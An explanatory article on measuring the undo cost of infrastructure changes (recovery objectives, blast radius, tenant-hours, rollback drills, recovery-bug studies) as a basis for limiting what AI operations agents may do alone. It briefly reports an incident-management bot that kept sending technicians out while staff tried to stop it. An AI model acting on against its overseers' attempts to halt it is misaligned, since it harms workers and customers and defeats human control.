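# Measuring undo cost with recovery objectives, blast radius and rollback drills

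## What undo cost is and which numbers stand in for it

Undo cost is what it takes to reverse a change to running computer infrastructure. Engineers make such changes all day when they install software, edit configuration, move traffic between machines and alter databases. Reversing a mistaken change takes time and labour, may lose data, and may leave customers without service in the meantime. Some effects are irreversible. Disaster recovery planners have long estimated parts of this cost. Their estimates have a new use now that companies let AI operations agents (AI systems that diagnose infrastructure faults and can carry out remedies) act on live services. An agent could be allowed to take actions with a low undo cost and required to ask a human about the rest.

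For example, an agent sees errors rising in one part of an online service and performs a failover, which moves that part's work from its current machines and database to a standby copy. If the agent misread the errors and the original machines were sound, then with luck an operator can point traffic back at them in minutes. But customers have meanwhile written new records to the standby, and someone has to copy those back or give them up. If the standby lagged a little at the time of the failover, the last orders before it exist only on the original, so each database has records the other lacks. Any payment reminders sent from the stale records can't be recalled.

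### The parts of the cost

Reversing a change can mean a rollback or a restore. A *rollback* returns software, configuration or a database schema (its layout of tables and columns) to an earlier version. A *restore* rebuilds lost or damaged data from a backup, snapshot or replica, and is usually much slower because it takes longer the more data there is. Pointing traffic back to the earlier version is a rollback, but reconciling two databases may need a restore.

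Undo cost also includes labour, which is easy to overlook. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, describes an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending field technicians out in error while staff tried to stop it. Cancelling the job tickets would not have recovered the hours the technicians spent on the road. Of the study's 695 cases, 42 fall under "no effective repair", though in the less autonomous systems the problem was mostly a false statement rather than an action.

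The part that cannot be reversed is harder to identify. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever made the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The mistaken failover fails the last condition as soon as one wrong reminder reaches a customer, even if the databases are restored cleanly. The paper accordingly grades actions from no effect (R0) through restorable, compensable and hard to recover to irreversible (R4), and concludes that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise notes that reverting a file on one machine does not retract a software release that others have already downloaded.

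### Recovery objectives and how organisations set them

Nobody can add all these parts into one figure in advance, so engineers use numbers that each measure part of the total. The best known come from disaster recovery planning. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) defined them for US federal agencies in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*.

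The *maximum tolerable downtime* (MTD) is the total outage time that the system's owner is willing to accept for a business process, such as paying invoices, taking every kind of impact into account. The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest that a system the process depends on can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems, the process and the MTD becomes unacceptable. The RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD, because people still have work to catch up on after the system comes back. The US Department of Energy's definition of *Maximum Allowable Downtime* describes that work as recreating lost data and testing the restored data for integrity.

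The *recovery point objective* (RPO) is the point before a disruption to which an organisation recovers its data. Measured in hours before the disruption, it is the most work the organisation is prepared to lose. NIST does not count the RPO as part of the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD).

Organisations set these values through a *business impact analysis*. Planners first list the processes that a system supports and estimate how an outage would affect each. In NIST's template, cost is a sample impact category, where more than $1 million in temporary staff, overtime and fees is "severe" and $75,000 is "minimal". The people who run each process then say how long they could manage without it. Planners next list the resources needed for recovery (servers, staff, data files, buildings) and rank the systems in the order they should be restored. The worked example, a process for paying vendor invoices,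 has an MTD of 72 hours, an RTO of 48 hours and an RPO of 12 hours.

NIST charts two costs against the length of an outage. The cost of disruption rises as the outage gets longer, while the cost of the recovery arrangements falls, since tape backups are cheaper than a mirrored system that can take over at once. NIST places the balance where the two curves cross, but this is a rule of thumb. Total cost is lowest where one more hour of outage adds as much to the cost of disruption as it saves on recovery arrangements, and the curves need not cross there.

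Not everyone uses the terms this way. TechTarget's *RPO vs. RTO*, a guide for IT staff, treats the RTO as another name for the maximum tolerable period of disruption, which removes the margin that NIST leaves for catching up. The guide also says that business units and management must set the values, because IT staff can only work out what it would take to meet them. At Ohio State University, staff instead record how fast they think a system can come back, rounded up to the next value on a fixed list, so a system needing 26 hours gets an RTO of 48. Rounding up is cautious, but the resulting "objective" is an estimate of capability. An RTO of 4 hours in a plan may therefore be what the business needs or what an engineer believes is possible, and neither is a measured recovery time.

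### Objectives and achieved values

The *achieved recovery time* is how long recovery took in a drill or incident, and the *achieved recovery point* is how much data was lost. Both can differ from the objectives. For example, suppose the database for the invoice process is backed up every 12 hours and the following happens.

| Hours from the failure | Event |
|---|---|
| −20 | Last backup that later proves readable |
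| −8 | Newer backup, which later proves unreadable |
| 0 | The invoice system fails |
| +3 | The responsible manager activates the recovery plan and work begins |
| +50 | The system runs again, on the data from the older backup |
| +66 | Staff finish re-entering lost invoices and checking the data |

The recovery point objective (RPO) was 12 hours, but the achieved recovery point was 20 hours. The planned backup schedule would have met the objective, but one bad backup caused the miss.

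Whether the team met the RTO of 48 hours depends on when the clock starts and stops, so an achieved recovery time means little without those two points. Exasol's *Terminology and timeline* counts from the disaster until the database runs again with the last good backup. By this measure the team took 50 hours and missed the RTO. NIST's glossary counts the time a system spends in the recovery phase, which begins only after someone has activated the plan, notified the staff and assembled the teams. That gives 47 hours, which is within the RTO. Ohio State stops its clock when IT hands the system back, before anyone checks the data. For the clerks who pay the invoices, the outage lasted 66 hours, still inside the MTD of 72.

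Even the vocabulary can be confusing. The body of NIST's guide defines the RPO as the point to which data "can" be recovered, while the glossary defines it as the point to which data "must" be recovered. TechTarget has a table of invented examples in which a critical application has a "planned RTO" of half an hour and an "actual RTO" of two hours, although an objective, strictly speaking, has no actual value. Commvault's *data views for recovery readiness*, a report in a backup product, separates the two by listing an "actual recovery time" beside the RTO for each computer. But the report uses the times of backup and restore operations, so it probably leaves out the time people spend noticing a fault and arguing about it.

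Recovery objectives also fit mistaken actions poorly because planners write them for declared disasters. Under NIST's procedure, a designated person activates the plan, and one suggested criterion is that the outage will probably last longer than the RTO. After a mistaken failover, there may be nothing to declare, because every machine looks healthy even though the service is running in the wrong place with the wrong data. The damage starts with the mistake and continues until somebody notices. Ohio State also tells staff choosing an RTO to assume that power, network and central authentication are working, and to leave out the time needed to bring up other systems theirs depends on. That may be reasonable for a flood in one server room, but an agent with wide permissions may have broken the network or the authentication itself.

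Under an RPO, an hour of debugging logs counts the same as an hour of payments. An RPO also covers only data written before the failure. If staff discover a corrupting change three hours late and restore the copy from before it, tenants lose three hours of legitimate later work that no RPO covers. In a small test of this effect, Waghmare and Sufi let a program edit four files, had a second writer change them afterwards, and then restored the saved originals. This erased the second writer's work from all four files. When the two edits were in different paragraphs, merging the versions removed the first edit and kept the second.

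### Blast radius and tenant-hours

*Blast radius* is the number of tenants, hosts or services that an action can harm if it goes wrong. It measures how far the harm can spread, which is separate from how long the harm lasts. A *tenant* is one customer of a service that many customers share, and a *host* is one of the machines the service runs on.

One way to limit the blast radius is to divide a service into *cells*, isolated copies that each serve a fixed subset of customers and share no state. Amazon Web Services describes this design in *What is a cell-based architecture?*, part of its guidance *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023). A thin router sends each request to the right cell, and a control plane creates cells, removes them and moves customers between them. If requests are spread evenly across ten cells, the failure of one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.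 Using cells need not multiply the hardware. Thirty hosts that served all customers together can be split into groups that each serve some of them, with a router added.

The running example is a service with 10,000 tenants in 20 cells of 500. Assume that each cell has ten hosts and that two more hosts run the shared router. A failover of one cell touches ten hosts and 500 tenants. A wrong setting on the router touches only two hosts but can cut off all 10,000 tenants. Switching off ten idle spare machines touches ten hosts and harms nobody. The count must also include dependent services. If a central billing program reads from every cell and halts when any cell returns strange results, a failover of one cell can also affect billing and, through it, tenants in the other 19 cells.

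A host count is the easiest to get beforehand, from an inventory, but it is the weakest measure of harm. The tenant count is the closest measure of harm. Dependent services are the hardest to count because dependency lists are rarely complete. Anyone comparing figures should also check what "blast radius" means in each source, because *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a study of self-modifying agents, uses it for a score of how much an agent's task outcomes shift after a change to the agent.

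Blast radius contains no duration: a cell that fails for ten seconds and a cell that fails for ten days both count as 500 tenants. Multiplying scope by time repairs this. If 500 tenants are each without service for two hours, the incident costs 1,000 *tenant-hours*. Tenants seldom all return at the same moment, however. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2016), in *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, describe recovery as a gradient, with different systems at different stages, rather than a switch from broken to fixed. The general form is then a sum over tenants, or equally the area under the curve of tenants still affected:

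$$H = \sum_i h_i = \int N(t)\,dt$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of hours for which tenant $i$ is affected and $N(t)$ is the number of tenants affected at time $t$.

Tenant-hours make incidents of different shapes comparable, but they don't show how the downtime was distributed. Five hundred tenants down for five minutes and one tenant down for almost two days give the same total, yet the single tenant may have passed its maximum tolerable downtime while the 500 barely noticed. The total also excludes lost data, staff labour and irreversible effects, so anyone who uses it has to record them alongside it.

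### The running example

Now let the agent fail over one cell of the example service by mistake. The operators believe that they can reverse this in 5 minutes. If all 500 tenants are without proper service for that time, the cost is

$$500 \times \tfrac{5}{60} \approx 42 \text{ tenant-hours.}$$

The figure holds only if someone starts the reversal immediately. If the mistake goes unnoticed for 20 minutes, the same reversal ends about 208 minutes after the mistake.

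An *autonomy threshold* is the rule that decides whether an agent may act alone or must ask a human. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a score for how safely the system can reverse an action. The action goes ahead if it scores 0.6 or above, and a human reviews it if it scores lower. A rule based on the 42 tenant-hours would probably allow the failover. But the 5 minutes is an untested estimate, and the operators can check it only by carrying out the reversal. The simplest way to do this is a *rollback drill*, a planned and timed rollback or restore. On a *game day*, staff respond to a failure that colleagues have caused or simulated, which also tests whether people notice the fault and know what to do. A *chaos experiment* injects a fault under controlled conditions, with a stated hypothesis, a limited scope and a condition for stopping. Some organisations, including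 US federal agencies, are required to test their contingency plans.

Such tests are meant to find *hidden failures*, which are faults in a standby procedure that stay unnoticed until someone uses or tests it. Suppose the procedure for returning to the original machines has one, perhaps an expired password in the script that redirects the traffic, and the data in both copies are damaged by the time the operators find it. They must then restore the 500 tenants from backup. The backup system can handle 50 tenants at a time and each batch takes 6 hours, so the operators must run ten batches in a row. The tenant-hours grow faster than the number of tenants because each batch waits for all the earlier ones.

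## What can be calculated before anything is tested

The operators in the running example have never moved a cell back to its original machines, but they can calculate much of the undo cost because they know how often they take backups, how fast the backup system copies data and how many tenants share a cell. Each calculation depends on assumptions, and when one of them is wrong, the true undo cost is usually higher than the calculated one.

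### Data loss

A database with a backup every 12 hours can lose more than 12 hours of work, because a backup takes time to finish. If the database fails just before the latest backup is complete, the operators must fall back on the one before it. With a backup interval $I$ and a time $d$ for each backup to finish and reach safe storage, the worst loss is

$$L = I + d.$$

*Designing for disasters* (Keeton, Santos and colleagues, 2004) builds formulas of this kind into a tool that chooses among storage designs. The model allows a backup to take as long as the interval between backups, so the worst loss is two intervals. For the invoice database, which is backed up every 12 hours, that means losing 24 hours of data, twice the recovery point objective (RPO). The worst loss is greater if a disaster destroys the whole building, because in the model the tapes of one full backup leave for an offsite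 vault only when the next full backup is complete.

| Protection | Worst data loss after a site disaster |
|---|---|
| Synchronous mirroring (a write counts as done only when the remote copy has it) | None |
| Mirroring in batches, one a minute | 2 minutes |
| Mirroring in batches, one an hour | 2 hours |
| Full backup every 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Weekly full backup with daily backups of changes | 360 hours |

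Mirroring in batches can lose two intervals because one batch is still filling up while the previous one is in transit.

These figures apply when hardware is destroyed. A mirror also copies a mistaken deletion, so operators cannot recover the data from it once the deletion has arrived. They need a snapshot or backup from before the mistake, and the loss depends on the age of that copy. The formula also assumes that the newest complete backup is readable. Each unreadable backup adds another interval to the loss.

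### Restore time

Copying time is the easiest part of a restore to calculate, because it is the amount of data divided by the throughput. Keeton and colleagues worked with 1.36 terabytes of data and a network link that carries 6 mebibytes a second, so copying everything back from a remote mirror takes more than 60 hours. The same link is easily fast enough for replication, since the system writes less than one mebibyte a second. An early version of their tool called for buying a tape library for the primary site because restoring over links sized for replication took so long.

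With outages costing $20,000 an hour and one disaster a year, the tool found that total cost was lowest with five links. The fifth link saves about three hours of copying, or $60,000, which is roughly what a link costs per year. A sixth would save only about $40,000. NIST's crossing curves replace this marginal comparison with a rule of thumb.

The slowest component limits throughput. In one of Keeton and colleagues' designs, tape drives beyond the eighth make no difference because the disk array cannot write any faster. Their cheapest design takes 42 hours to recover, mostly because they allow 24 hours to order and install replacement equipment and 10 more to configure it.

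Their model covers preparation and copying. It has no term for noticing the fault, deciding to restore or checking the restored data, and a fuller formula has to add them:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{prepare}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{verify}}$$

Here $S$ is the amount of data and $B$ is the throughput. Suppose that 50 tenants of the example service hold 9 terabytes, the backup system restores 500 megabytes a second and spare machines are ready. Copying the data takes 5 hours. If the operators notice the mistake after 20 minutes, spend 40 minutes deciding to restore and check the data for an hour afterwards, the tenants are back 7 hours after the mistake. If the mistake happens at night and nobody notices for 8 hours, the total is nearly 15 hours on the same hardware. A design document cannot supply the times people take to notice the mistake, decide to restore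 and check the data.

### Restoring tenants in batches

Five hours of copying and one of checking make up the 6 hours that each batch of 50 tenants takes in the running example. Let there be $N$ tenants in batches of $b$, with each batch taking $t$ hours. Batch number $j$ ends after $jt$ hours, and its $b$ tenants have been without service all that time. The total in tenant-hours is

$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{N/b} b\,j\,t = \frac{tN}{2}\left(\frac{N}{b}+1\right).$$

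For a single batch of 50 tenants, this formula gives 300 tenant-hours. For all 500 tenants in the cell, it gives 16,500, which is 55 times as many tenant-hours for ten times as many tenants. In that case, the average tenant waits 33 hours and the last batch waits 60. The formula only includes time from the start of the first batch, so each hour spent on detection and decision before then adds another 500 tenant-hours.

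Smaller batches hardly help if throughput is the limit. If each restore takes proportionally less time, restoring one tenant at a time would still total about 15,000 tenant-hours, whereas doubling the throughput would halve that total.

The derivation assumes that every batch takes equally long and succeeds at the first attempt. Repeating a failed first batch holds up all 500 tenants for 6 hours and adds 3,000 tenant-hours of delay, while repeating the last batch adds 300. It is therefore worth trying the procedure on one or two tenants before the first full batch.

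### Blast radius from the architecture

The number of tenants who need restoring depends on the architecture. With $n$ equal cells, a fault that stays inside one cell reaches $1/n$ of the tenants. The running example has 20 cells, so the share is 5%.

AWS argues that cells of a fixed, tested size fail less often and recover faster. This is its reply to an objection it raises itself, that $n$ cells have $n$ times as many failures, each with $1/n$ of the impact, so the average harm stays the same. The batch formula supports the point about recovery. If all 10,000 tenants needed restoring at once, the same backup system would take 50 days and the harm would total about 6 million tenant-hours. Twenty separate incidents, each affecting one cell, would total 330,000 tenant-hours.

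The $1/n$ share is correct only while the fault stays in its cell. AWS calls the shared router a single point of failure, and its *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that interactions between cells reduce the expected gain in availability. If a data centre zone goes down, so does every cell in it. A bad release reaches every cell if engineers install it everywhere at once, so AWS recommends deploying in waves.

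A simple correction is to let $q$ be the probability that a fault in one cell spreads to all of them. The expected share of tenants affected is then

$$\frac{1-q}{n} + q.$$

An architecture diagram isn't enough to determine $q$. If $q$ is 5%, the expected share in the running example is 9.75%, or 975 tenants instead of 500. With 100 cells, the share would still be almost 6%, because adding cells doesn't change $q$.

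Another technique, *shuffle sharding*, gives each tenant its own combination of machines. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* starts from eight workers, which could be servers or databases. If engineers divide them into four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash both workers of its pair takes down a quarter of all customers. Under shuffle sharding each customer gets any two of the eight workers, and the number of possible pairs is

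$$\binom{8}{2} = \frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28.$$

Now the same harmful requests cut off only the customers who have exactly the same pair, about 1 in 28.

The number of customers affected when a pair of workers crashes depends on how their software handles failed requests. Of the 28 possible pairs, one is the crashed pair, 12 share one worker with it and 15 share none. Customers on the 12 overlapping pairs keep their service only if their software retries on the other worker and that worker can carry the extra load. Without retries, customers on 13 of the 28 pairs see failures. That is 46% of customers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs, though most of the 46% lose only about half their requests.

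The benefit grows quickly with the number of machines. AWS's Route 53, which translates domain names into network addresses, assigns each customer domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows 730 billion combinations. For a smaller system in which each tenant gets four of 50 partitions, Grafana's *Configure shuffle sharding* gives a 71% chance that two random tenants share none. AWS's older post *Shuffle Sharding* lists 56 pairs for eight workers instead of 28, because it counts each pair in both orders. Its figure of 1 in 1,680 for groups of four should likewise be 1 in 70.

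The 1 in 28 figure applies when one customer's requests cause the harm. If an agent puts a bad setting on four of the eight workers, both workers fail in 6 of the 28 pairs, which cuts off 21% of customers. A bad setting on all eight cuts off everyone. AWS also notes that shuffle sharding is harder for components that hold data, and those components are the hardest to restore.

### Hidden failures

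The calculations so far assume that the rollback or restore works when needed. Reliability engineers have a standard way to estimate the chance that it fails, developed for standby safety equipment such as the valve that stops a storage tank from overfilling.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, assume that hidden failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ and that engineers test the equipment at intervals of $\tau$. The chance that it has failed by time $t$ after a test is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over the interval gives

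$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

The formula includes a factor of one half because an interval contains a failure with probability of about $\lambda\tau$, and the failure happens midway through on average. The formula appears in the literature on IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Applying it to a rollback path is an analogy with no support in the standard.

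Suppose the path back to a cell's original machines breaks once every 20 months on average, so $\lambda$ is 0.05 a month. With monthly tests, the path is broken about 2.5% of the time, and with quarterly tests, about 7.5%. After two years without a test, the approximation no longer holds, and the exact chance that the path is broken is $1 - e^{-0.05 \times 24}$, or about 70%.

Even a 2.5% chance of a broken rollback matters, because a working rollback takes 42 tenant-hours and the restore needed after a broken one takes 16,500. The expected total is about 450 tenant-hours with monthly tests, nearly all of it from the rare failure, and almost 1,300 with quarterly tests.

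The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure and that repair leaves the equipment as good as new. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the first assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because a full test is often impractical or even dangerous. In *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, a valve tested fully every four years has an average failure probability of 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months lowers this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because they never exercise some parts.

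Rollback drills have the same weakness. Suppose that a monthly drill redirects traffic but restores no data, and that it can detect faults arriving at 0.03 a month. The other faults, at 0.02 a month, come to light only in a full restore once a year. The formula then gives

$$\frac{0.03 \times 1}{2} + \frac{0.02 \times 12}{2} = 13.5\%,$$

which is over five times the figure for complete monthly tests. The team would be holding a successful drill nearly every month all the while.

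A second undo route helps less when a single fault can break both routes. Suppose a cell has two routes that each break at a rate of 0.05 a month, and the operators test both every quarter. If the routes fail independently, Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for a pair, $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, gives a 0.75% chance that both are broken. If one fault in ten breaks both, perhaps because both scripts read the same password store, the chance rises to about 1.4%, and shared faults account for more than half of that.

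*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes the average in IEC 61508 as primarily oriented towards hardware, which can fail while it stands idle. A programming error, by contrast, is there from the start, and in the simplest model the software has the same chance of failing at every use, however recent the last test. The $\lambda\tau/2$ result therefore suits the parts of a rollback path that fail because something around them changes, for example when a password expires, a schema is altered or a server is renamed. Errors in the script itself need a separate allowance. More frequent testing reduces that allowance only when a test reveals an error and someone fixes it.

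Changes do not arrive at a steady rate either. A single database migration can cause a fault and also break the old rollback script that operators need to undo it. The average applies to a random moment, but people need rollbacks mostly just after a change, when the rollback path is more likely than usual to be broken. Testing after every risky release may therefore be more useful than testing on the first of each month.

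HSE adds the condition that tests must be much more frequent than real demands, since otherwise a fault is likely to show up first in a real emergency. This condition fits a restore from backup that a company needs once in several years, but not a rollback that an agent uses every week, because each use is also a test and tenants are harmed when it reveals a hidden failure.

### How many drills are enough

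With one break in 20 months, about 19 of 20 monthly drills find nothing wrong, so one clean drill is weak evidence. Suppose that a rollback fails with probability $p$ each time. The chance of $n$ clean drills in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers call the approximation the *rule of three* and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For rollback, the upper limit on the failure rate is 22% after a year of clean monthly drills, 9.5% after 30 clean drills and 1% after 300. Teams that accept less certainty can choose another confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests for small trials. At 90% confidence, the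 3 in the rule becomes 2.3.

After three clean drills, the upper limit on the failure probability is 63%. This is not an estimate of that probability; it means only that three drills cannot rule out a very unreliable procedure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Similarly, a drill that ends when the servers respond, before anyone compares the data, may count as clean when it was not.

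Applying the rule to rollbacks instead of patients requires two more assumptions. The drills must be independent, with no shared cause that makes them succeed or fail together. They must also resemble the real event, with the same procedure, data volume and load. Three hundred monthly drills would take 25 years, and the service would no longer be the same by then. The example company could drill each of its 20 cells monthly and reach 300 in 15 months, but the cells share a rollback script, so a single fault in it could break them all. Running one script 300 times in one week on the same machines provides little more evidence than running it once. If a drill fails and an engineer rewrites the script, the count for the new script starts again from zero.

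Similar reasoning gives a limit on how long an undo takes. Nuclear engineers use a result known as *Wilks' formula* to find safety limits from a small number of computer simulations. A random drill has a 95% chance of finishing within the 95th percentile of undo time, the duration that only one undo in 20 exceeds. The chance that all $N$ drills finish within it is $0.95^N$. The longest drill is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with confidence

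$$1 - 0.95^N,$$

the form given in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*. This first passes 95% at 59 drills. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is convenient because nobody knows the distribution of undo times in advance. It does need independent drills under the same conditions as a real undo. A computer model can supply those at will, and a live service cannot.

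The longest of 59 drill times is a crude limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that it tends to lie well above the true 95th percentile. Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found in a simulation exercise that it varied widely between sets of runs, and recommended using the third-largest value or lower from a bigger sample. According to OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, the second-largest of 93 results gives the same confidence as the largest of 59. It also still gives a limit if one drill never finishes, whereas a single such drill among 59 leaves no limit.

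Neither version covers the slowest 1 in 20 undos. If the path back to the original machines is broken 2.5% of the time, there is a 22% chance that 59 independent drills all succeed. The operators would then have a reassuring limit on undo time, perhaps ten minutes, and no evidence of the failure that loses 16,500 tenant-hours.

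## Why rollback and recovery code is tested least

Studies of real bugs may help estimate the failure rate that the formulas for hidden failures need. Three studies of open-source systems support the claim that code that runs only after something has gone wrong often contains faults that ordinary tests would have found. Engineers often claim that rollback and recovery code is the least tested code they run, but this remains unproven because none of the three studies compares how thoroughly developers test rollback code and other code.

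### What the bug studies measured

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines a random sample of 198 severe failures that users reported in five distributed systems (software spread over many machines). The systems were the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the file system HDFS, and the batch-processing system MapReduce. The researchers read the reports, source code and patches, and reproduced 73 of the failures. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of those 48, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal, but the *error handler*, the code for dealing with it, responded incorrectly.

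Many of these mistakes were trivial. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8%, the handler shut down the whole system over a minor error. In 2%, the programmer had left a "TODO" note where the handling should have been, and one such missing handler took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Another 23% involved mistakes specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines once would have exposed them.

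The 92% is the share of catastrophes that involved a bad handler. It doesn't measure how many handlers are bad because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, their sample leaves out all the errors that handlers dealt with correctly. The sample also includes only 48 catastrophes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97%, and 21 of the 48 came from HBase. Still, only 25% of the less serious failures involved bad error handling. The researchers also wrote a program that searches code for the trivial patterns, and it found 121 new bugs in nine systems, so the mistakes were not limited to the sample.

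Crash recovery is closer to rollback than error handling is, because it also has to rebuild a working state from stored data. *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2018) examined 103 bugs in the code that takes over when a machine crashes or restarts. Users or developers had reported them in Cassandra, HBase, MapReduce and the coordination service ZooKeeper between 2011 and early 2014. In 17 cases the software failed to back up data it would need or mismanaged the backups, and in 29 it restored the wrong state. Of the 103 bugs, 38% put machines or the whole cluster out of service, compared with 18% in the larger collection they were chosen from.

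Gao and colleagues infer from some simple errors, such as code that misread its own stored data, that developers may not test recovery enough, though they did not measure test coverage. The problem may also be partly that recovery is hard to test. A tester could trigger 32 of the bugs in their study by crashing a machine at a quiet moment, but the other 71 needed a crash while some machine was in a particular internal state.

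Upgrades resemble rollbacks even more closely, since a rollback is a change of version in the opposite direction. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 123 failures from eight systems that occur only during an upgrade. Two thirds were catastrophic, compared with 24% of failures in general. Of the 112 whose reports named a version, 70 had reached released software. None needed more than three machines to reproduce, and almost 90% needed no special timing. By the study's criteria, half needed only the project's own stress test with default settings. The projects' existing tests would therefore have caught many of these failures if they had been run across an upgrade. According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, independent reviewers reproduced the results from the published material, which includes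 the data set and an analysis script.

Even this study provides little evidence of how often rollbacks work. Zhang and colleagues note that some users whose upgrade failed may have returned to the old version and never filed a report. Their sample therefore misses many successful rollbacks and includes failed ones only by accident.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) directly measured how often rollback succeeds in embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body such as a robot. The experiment upgraded a component, then disturbed the running system with sensor noise, slow actuators or other changes, and rolled back when performance became bad enough. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, with 48 attempts in each repetition of the experiment. A failure rate of about one in five is poor for a system designed to roll back, but the rate for a database or a web service could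 be very different.

### Rare use and damaged starting points

A large internet company can deploy software thousands of times a day, and each deployment also tests the deployment procedure. Teams test rollback this way only when a release fails and they choose to go back. As the earlier calculation suggested, a procedure that nobody has tested for two years may well be broken. Wednesday Wisdom, a newsletter by a site reliability engineer, describes a well-known website that had not rolled back a release in about ten years. Its engineers fixed each bad release with another release instead.

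A deployment normally starts from a healthy system running one known version, but a rollback has to start from whatever state the failure left. In the example service, engineers upgrade the ten hosts in a cell one at a time. If the upgrade stops partway, one to nine hosts may be running the new version. If hosts can also fail and restart individually, any of the 1,022 possible mixtures of old and new can occur. A test that upgrades all ten hosts and then returns them all to the old version covers only the mixtures it happens to pass through.

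The data may be in a mixed state too. In one of Gao and colleagues' ZooKeeper bugs, the software had to change two files together, but a crash between the writes left one new and the other old. In an HBase bug, one machine crashed, and another locked its data to take over but then crashed too, leaving the lock in place and the data unreachable. In 15 of the 103 bugs, a second crash like this happened during recovery.

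Testers can find most such bugs without trying every combination of crashes and restarts. At most three crashes and one restart were enough to trigger 87% of the bugs, and 97% needed no more than four machines. Choosing when to crash a machine is difficult because random crashes rarely hit the short interval between two writes.

### The old version must read what the new one wrote

A rollback can return the software exactly to its earlier version and still fail. For example, a program might look up a number in a cache (a fast temporary store) and go to the database only if the cache is empty. A bug in version 2 writes the letter "x" to the cache instead of the correct value, 1, and the program crashes when it tries to treat "x" as a number. The operators roll back to version 1, which finds "x" in the cache and crashes with the same error.

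In this example the crash came before version 2 wrote "x" to the database, so deleting the cache entry repairs the service. But a rollback script deletes the entry only if somebody thought to include that step. A test that starts version 1 with an empty cache would pass despite the fault. If the bad value had reached the database, the operators would have to restore the database or run a program to correct the records.

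Using a tool that automates upgrade tests, Zhang and colleagues found a worse case in Cassandra. Version 4.0 does not support one of the table formats that version 3.11.4 allowed, so it fails to start on data in that format. Before it stops, it writes log files that version 3.11.4 cannot read, which makes 3.11.4 crash as well. An operator who tries the upgrade and then rolls back cannot start either version.

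After an upgrade, the new version must be able to read old data, and after a rollback, the old version must be able to read new data in a format its programmers could not have foreseen. A format change can therefore be compatible with an upgrade but not a rollback, or the reverse. The table assumes that software ignores fields it does not recognise, as programs using Google's Protocol Buffers format normally do.

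| Change in the new version | New version reads old data (upgrade) | Old version reads new data (rollback) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a required field | Fails, because old data lack it | Works |
| Removes a required field | Works | Fails, because the old version insists on it |
| Makes a required field optional | Works | Fails whenever the new version leaves it out |
| Inserts an entry in the middle of a numbered list of options | Misreads later entries | Misreads later entries |

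The first row describes a real HBase bug in which one added field crashed the upgraded machine. An upgrade test would catch that bug, but any test that stops after the upgrade would miss the problems in the second and third rows. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a checker that compares the data formats of different versions without running the software, and it reported 878 incompatibilities in seven systems. The checker classes the removal of a required field as an error but a change from required to optional as only a warning, even though that change can prevent the old version from starting after a rollback.

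*On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) observes that reverting a script to its earlier source code is easy to automate, while undoing changes to a schema or data may require manual work. It adds that failing over to standby machines does not help once the faulty release is on those machines too.

### Tests that stop too early and paths without owners

Common testing tools start one version of the software, run it and check the results. An upgrade test needs two versions, one after the other or side by side. A rollback test needs the old version, then the new one, then the old one again, with realistic data written at each stage.

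The extra stages take time. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C et al., 2026) reports that a distributed database can perform hundreds of thousands of ordinary operations a second, while one upgrade takes tens of seconds or minutes. Automatic testing tools usually depend on trying huge numbers of inputs, so this delay severely limits them. The paper's tool tracks which data the old version stores and runs an upgrade only when the data look unusual in a way that a format change might affect. It found 15 previously unknown format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Developers have confirmed eight, and six of the 15 crash the cluster. These bugs occur in upgrades, which users of all three systems perform regularly.

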